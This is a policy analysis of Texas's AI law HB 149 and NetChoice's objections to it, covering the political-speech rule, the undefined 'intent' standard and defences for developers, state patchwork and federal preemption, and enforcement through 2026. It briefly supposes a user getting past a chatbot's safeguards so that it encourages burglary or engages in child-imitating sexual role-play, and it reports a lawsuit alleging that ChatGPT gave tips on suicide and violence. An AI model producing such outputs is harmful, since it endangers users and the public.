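Little evidence connects NetChoice to the change. NetChoice had commented on the October draft, and Capriglione moved towards its position that Texas should rely on existing discrimination law. But the free-market coalition had wanted the same thing, so it is unclear from the result whose argument persuaded him. Czerniawski told the House committee that "numerous groups, including ours" had identified the provisions that Capriglione removed. He did not mention NetChoice, and neither did Ward or Pluribus News when they explained the overhaul.

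NetChoice submitted its testimony too late to have caused the rewrite. It was also unlikely to have requested the new bill's viewpoint rule, which would have restricted how online platforms use AI to moderate political speech. At the time, NetChoice was already fighting Texas in court over HB 20.

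## Why did NetChoice oppose HB 149, and were its objections met?

NetChoice objected that HB 149 restricted how online platforms moderate political speech, exposed AI companies to liability for what users do with their systems, and added to the patchwork of state AI laws. Lawmakers removed the political speech rule less than six weeks after Capriglione filed the bill. They also gave companies a defence when other people misuse their systems, but never defined "intent". No amendment could have met the third objection, because any state AI law would add to the patchwork.

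### The testimony

NetChoice submitted written testimony to the House Committee on Delivery of Government Efficiency and published a short summary of it. In the summary, NetChoice called a few parts of the bill "unobjectionable", such as its rules against government abuse of AI and its narrow ban on systems for making child sexual abuse material. It said the rest had "a few fatal flaws" and described each in one sentence. No fuller version has been found, so some of the reasoning behind the objections has to be inferred.

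The summary is undated but seems to describe the bill as filed. Its objections are to liability for users' prompts, which the committee largely dealt with on 2 April, and to the viewpoint rule, which the House removed on 22 April.

NetChoice does not appear in the legislature's records of the hearings. The Texas House of Representatives' *Witness List* (2025) for 26 March lists one opponent, James Czerniawski of Americans for Prosperity. NetChoice is also missing from the Texas House of Representatives' *Compilation of Public Comments* (2025) and the Texas Senate's *Witness List* (2025) for 1 May. NetChoice may have written to committee members directly, but it evidently did not argue its case in person at either hearing.

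TechNet, another technology trade association, and the Texas Association of Business testified at both hearings without taking a side on HB 149. The Insights Association, which represents market researchers, said it would prefer federal regulation but supported the bill as "a sensible, measured approach".

The table shows how the wording that NetChoice disliked changed.

| Issue | As filed | House committee substitute | As signed |
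|---|---|---|---|
| Political speech online | No use of AI to restrict users over political speech | No intentional restrictions, unless the speech breaks published terms of service or another exception applies | No such rule |
| Encouraging self-harm, violence or crime | No AI "intentionally developed or deployed" to do so | No AI that "intentionally aims" to do so | Same as substitute |
| Definition of intent | None | None | None |
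| Defence when someone else misuses the system | None | Yes | Yes |

### The viewpoint rule and HB 20

Texas passed HB 20 in 2021, after Republicans accused large social media companies of silencing conservatives. The law forbids platforms with more than 50 million monthly users in the United States to "censor" people because of their viewpoint. Its definition of censorship includes demoting a post or cutting off the money it earns. NetChoice sued, arguing that platforms have the same editorial freedom as newspapers when they decide which posts to show.

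NetChoice said HB 149 tried to "re-litigate" that dispute, and the bill's wording supports the comparison. Section 551.056 of the bill as Capriglione filed it barred online services from using AI to "block, ban, remove, de-platform, demonetize, debank, de-boost, restrict" or otherwise discriminate against users over their political speech. All of those verbs except "debank" also appear in HB 20's definition of censorship.

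HB 149 was narrower than HB 20 because it covered only political speech and only the use of AI. The AI limit would have made little difference to large platforms, which rely on automated systems to screen and rank posts. In other ways the new rule went further. It had no minimum number of users, so it could have applied to a small hobby forum with an AI filter, and it carried fines, whereas HB 20 relies mainly on court orders.

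Suppose a platform bans slurs, and its AI filter removes a post that uses one in an argument about immigration. The filed bill made exceptions for illegal speech, credible threats, obscenity, unlawful deepfakes and violations of intellectual property, but a slur is usually none of these. The platform would argue that it removed the post because of the slur, not the politics. The attorney general could answer that the platform had still removed political speech.

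The Supreme Court had considered HB 20 in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), together with a similar Florida law. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that a platform engages in expression when it selects and orders other people's posts under its own content standards. The First Amendment protects that expression, and a state may not override it merely to produce a better balance of views. Kagan added that Texas was unlikely to succeed in applying HB 20 to feeds such as Facebook's News Feed.

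The Supreme Court did not strike down either law in *Moody*, though NetChoice calls the decision a "victory". NetChoice had brought a facial challenge, which asks a court to block a law altogether rather than only in particular situations. To win, it had to show that the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweighed its constitutional ones. The lower courts had concentrated on news feeds and not properly examined other services, such as direct messages. The Supreme Court therefore threw out both appeals court decisions, including the Florida decision in NetChoice's favour, and sent the cases back.

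Justice Samuel Alito, joined by two colleagues, agreed with that result but considered the majority's remarks about feeds nonbinding. NetChoice still had good reason to be pleased, because five justices had endorsed its main principle about feeds and the Court had vacated a decision upholding HB 20. But the case was still pending when Capriglione filed HB 149.

Texas might have tried to defend the new rule by arguing that it regulated AI. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority in *Moody*, asked whether a platform makes an expressive choice if it tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and lets the tool decide what that means. Her question could have helped Texas where a platform left that judgement entirely to AI, but much less where staff wrote detailed rules and used AI to apply them. The filed bill covered both cases.

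At the House hearing, Czerniawski (2025) also relied on *Moody*, warning that Texas would spend taxpayers' money defending a rule that contradicted the decision. He added that the bill treated political viewpoint like a protected characteristic, which would expand discrimination law at the expense of companies' free speech rights.

Czerniawski said he understood the frustration with platforms, but he wanted lawmakers to use a separate bill to stop government from pressuring platforms. His main example was *Murthy v. Missouri*, a case about federal officials' contacts with social media companies, including over COVID-19 posts. The example is imperfect because the Supreme Court ruled that the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue and never decided whether the officials had broken the law.

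The filed bill required courts to read the rule consistently with the Constitution and with Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from many lawsuits over users' posts. Platforms could have cited that requirement in court, but it would not have made clear in advance which posts they could remove.

### How the House removed the rule

The April substitute for Capriglione's bill limited the rule to intentional acts and exempted speech that broke a company's published terms of service. The exemption would have protected the platform in the example about slurs, but it would also have let companies avoid most of the rule by writing broad terms.

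However, the substitute created a new problem. One clause banned the intentional use of AI on an online service to block, remove or "otherwise limit an individual", without mentioning politics. Read literally, the clause applied to blocking anyone for any reason unless an exception covered the speech.

Capriglione then replaced the whole section on the House floor. His amendment, as published by the Texas Legislature, bars a person from developing or deploying an AI system with the "sole intent" of infringing rights under the US Constitution. The House adopted it 147 to 0, according to its journal for 22 April.

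The Senate later made the replacement safer for companies. The final text of Capriglione's bill adds that the section may not be read to "create or expand" any constitutional right. The committee version described in the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025), dated 20 May, did not yet include that sentence.

The legislature replaced the political viewpoint rule with one that poses little threat to content moderation. The First Amendment generally restricts the government, not private companies, so a platform that removes a user's post does not normally infringe that user's constitutional rights. The attorney general would also have to prove that infringing rights was the system's only purpose, and a platform could easily point to others, such as keeping users and advertisers happy.

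Americans for Prosperity softened its position after the House vote. Its representative registered as neutral for the Senate hearing, and the Senate's list shows nobody against the bill. The removal of the viewpoint rule probably explains much of the change, since that rule had been the group's most specific complaint in March.

### Liability for what users prompt

NetChoice also warned that the bill's "unclear definition of 'intent'" would make developers and deployers liable for illegal outputs that users prompt. In fact, the filed bill did not define intent at all.

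The danger is clearest with a general-purpose chatbot. Suppose a user gets around its safeguards and persuades it to encourage him to commit a burglary. Section 551.051 of the filed bill prohibited intentionally developing or deploying an AI system to encourage crime, violence or self-harm. The developer had tried to prevent this, so it seems at first to have had no such intent.

But "intent" has more than one meaning in law, and HB 149, which imposes civil penalties, does not specify which one applies. Under Texas criminal law, people intend a result only if they consciously aim to cause it. Tort law can also treat people as intending a result that they know is substantially certain to follow. A company with hundreds of millions of users knows that some of them will defeat its safeguards, so under the broader meaning the attorney general could argue that the company intended the illegal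 outputs.

A court would probably have rejected that argument even under the filed text. Courts tend to reserve the broader meaning for harm to a particular person or small group, not harm that is statistically certain to happen to someone. Still, fines could reach $200,000, so developers had reason to want a clearer answer.

The House committee added two protections on 2 April. It reworded the ban to cover AI that someone develops or deploys "in a manner that intentionally aims to" encourage harm or crime, which ties intent more closely to the harmful result. It also added a defence for companies whose systems "another person uses" in a prohibited way. The Texas House of Representatives' *Bill Analysis* confirms that the filed bill had no such defence. Both changes are in the final law.

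The Business Software Alliance, a trade group for software companies, also raised the issue. It asked the committee to consider how the prohibitions would affect companies "along the AI value chain", meaning the firms that build, adapt and sell a system. The Texas e-Health Alliance mentioned in its comments for the 26 March hearing that a substitute was already being prepared.

The new defence fits the burglary example well, but its wording is loose. It applies when another person uses a system "in a manner prohibited by this chapter", and the chapter mostly prohibits developing, distributing and deploying AI. Typing a prompt into a chatbot is none of these. A court would probably apply the defence anyway, because the defence would otherwise cover very little.

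The wording could also protect companies that intend misuse. A company might deliberately build a system to help burglars, then claim the defence because the burglars, not the company, used it. A court would have good reason to reject this reading because it would defeat much of the purpose of the ban. The law would have been clearer if the defence had excluded such companies.

NetChoice's worry applies most to a ban on chatbots that hold sexual conversations while imitating children, which senators added after its testimony. The Senate committee's version covered any system "capable of" such conversations, much like HB 1709's rule on image generators. The final law instead bans intentionally developing or distributing a system that "engages in" them. It is unclear whether the developer must intend the sexual conversations or only intend to release the chatbot. If a user pushed an ordinary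 chatbot into this kind of role-play, its developer might have to rely on the misuse defence.

### The state patchwork

NetChoice's remaining complaint was that HB 149 would add to a "state-by-state patchwork" while the Trump administration was still developing a federal approach. A company that operates nationally may have to study fifty sets of rules, which a start-up can afford less easily than Google.

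The patchwork argument is weaker against HB 149 than it would have been against HB 1709. Differing state laws burden companies most when they require different assessments, reports and notices, and HB 149 requires none of these from most private companies. It also stops Texas cities and counties from making their own AI rules. In March 2025 there was no comprehensive federal AI law, so NetChoice was asking Texas to hold back without knowing when Congress would act or what it would do.

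A draft of the 2025 federal budget bill contained a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The Texas Tribune noted in May that the moratorium could block HB 149 before it took effect. Under the Senate's version, states that enforced AI laws risked losing federal funds.

Governor Abbott addressed a possible federal ban on enforcement in a message accompanying the signed text of HB 149. He wrote that he was signing because it was "unclear what federal law may ultimately say". If Congress prohibited enforcement, he would instruct state agencies to do what was needed to protect federal funding. He was prepared to let federal policy override the new law, though he did not endorse NetChoice's argument against a patchwork of state laws.

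The conflict never arose because on 1 July 2025, nine days after Abbott signed HB 149, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip the moratorium from the budget bill. The Texas law took effect on schedule in January 2026.

President Trump tried another approach in December 2025 with Executive Order 14365, which created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told the Federal Trade Commission to explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs. NetChoice praised the order, but HB 149 stayed in force because an executive order cannot repeal a state law.

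The FTC published a proposed policy statement on 1 July 2026. In its comments on the proposal, NetChoice (2026) still complained of a "growing patchwork of state laws", but it doubted that the FTC could fix the problem. It pointed out that the federal ban on deceptive practices contains no express preemption clause, and that a nonbinding policy statement would not stop a state attorney general from suing. It wanted the FTC to identify conflicting state laws in a report to Congress and recommend a statute that would displace them.

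The comments do not mention the Texas act. Their main example is Colorado's original AI law, which xAI, a NetChoice member, challenged in court in April 2026. NetChoice may have found Colorado a more useful example because the FTC proposal concerned laws that change what AI models produce. HB 149 does not obviously do that, since it bans only intentional discrimination.

NetChoice returned to its other two Texas objections in the FTC comments. It cited *Moody* for the principle that filtering and ranking content is protected editorial activity. It also argued that a firm should not be liable for a business partner's decisions about an AI system's outputs when the firm neither knows about nor controls those decisions. It explained that a laboratory that trains a model may never learn that a particular customer-service app uses the model. The Texas misuse defence reflects a similar idea, but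 it protects a company whether or not the company knew about the misuse.

### Enforcement and litigation in late 2026

There are no known enforcement actions under the Texas act. This is unsurprising because investigations depend on a complaint system that was not due until September 2026.

Texas has pursued AI companies under other laws. In October 2026, Attorney General Ken Paxton sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that they marketed ChatGPT as safe while its safeguards were failing. *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Paxton brought the case under the state's deceptive trade practices laws. He wants penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, and court orders that would keep minors off ChatGPT and stop it from giving users tips on suicide and violence.

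The case shows why an attorney general might prefer the older law. HB 149 bans AI that encourages suicide only if someone intends that result, and intent would be very hard to prove against the maker of a general-purpose chatbot. In a deception case, the state can focus on what the company told its customers. The suit also lends some support to NetChoice's argument that existing law already applies to AI, though here the existing law may be more demanding than HB 149 for technology companies like those NetChoice represents.

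HB 149 would also be harder to challenge on constitutional grounds now than the filed bill would have been. To sue before the state enforces a law, a trade association generally has to show that a member faces a credible threat of enforcement for something the law arguably forbids. Under the filed viewpoint rule, any platform that used AI to moderate political posts could have made that case. The enacted law's constitutional-rights provision applies only to those whose sole intent is to infringe people's rights, and few companies would want to tell a judge that this was their intent.

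Nathan Johnson, who won the November 2026 election for attorney general, will soon be responsible for enforcing the law. He will be the first Democrat in the post for almost 30 years (Klibanoff, 2026, *Nathan Johnson wins Texas attorney general’s office in big upset*). Johnson was a state senator in 2025, when all 31 senators voted for HB 149. Law360's *Attys Consider Corporate Implications Of Blue Texas* reported that he and the incoming governor have promised more industry regulation and consumer protection. Because the legislature left "intent" undefined, Johnson will have some room to argue for a broader meaning, but the courts will decide whether to accept it.
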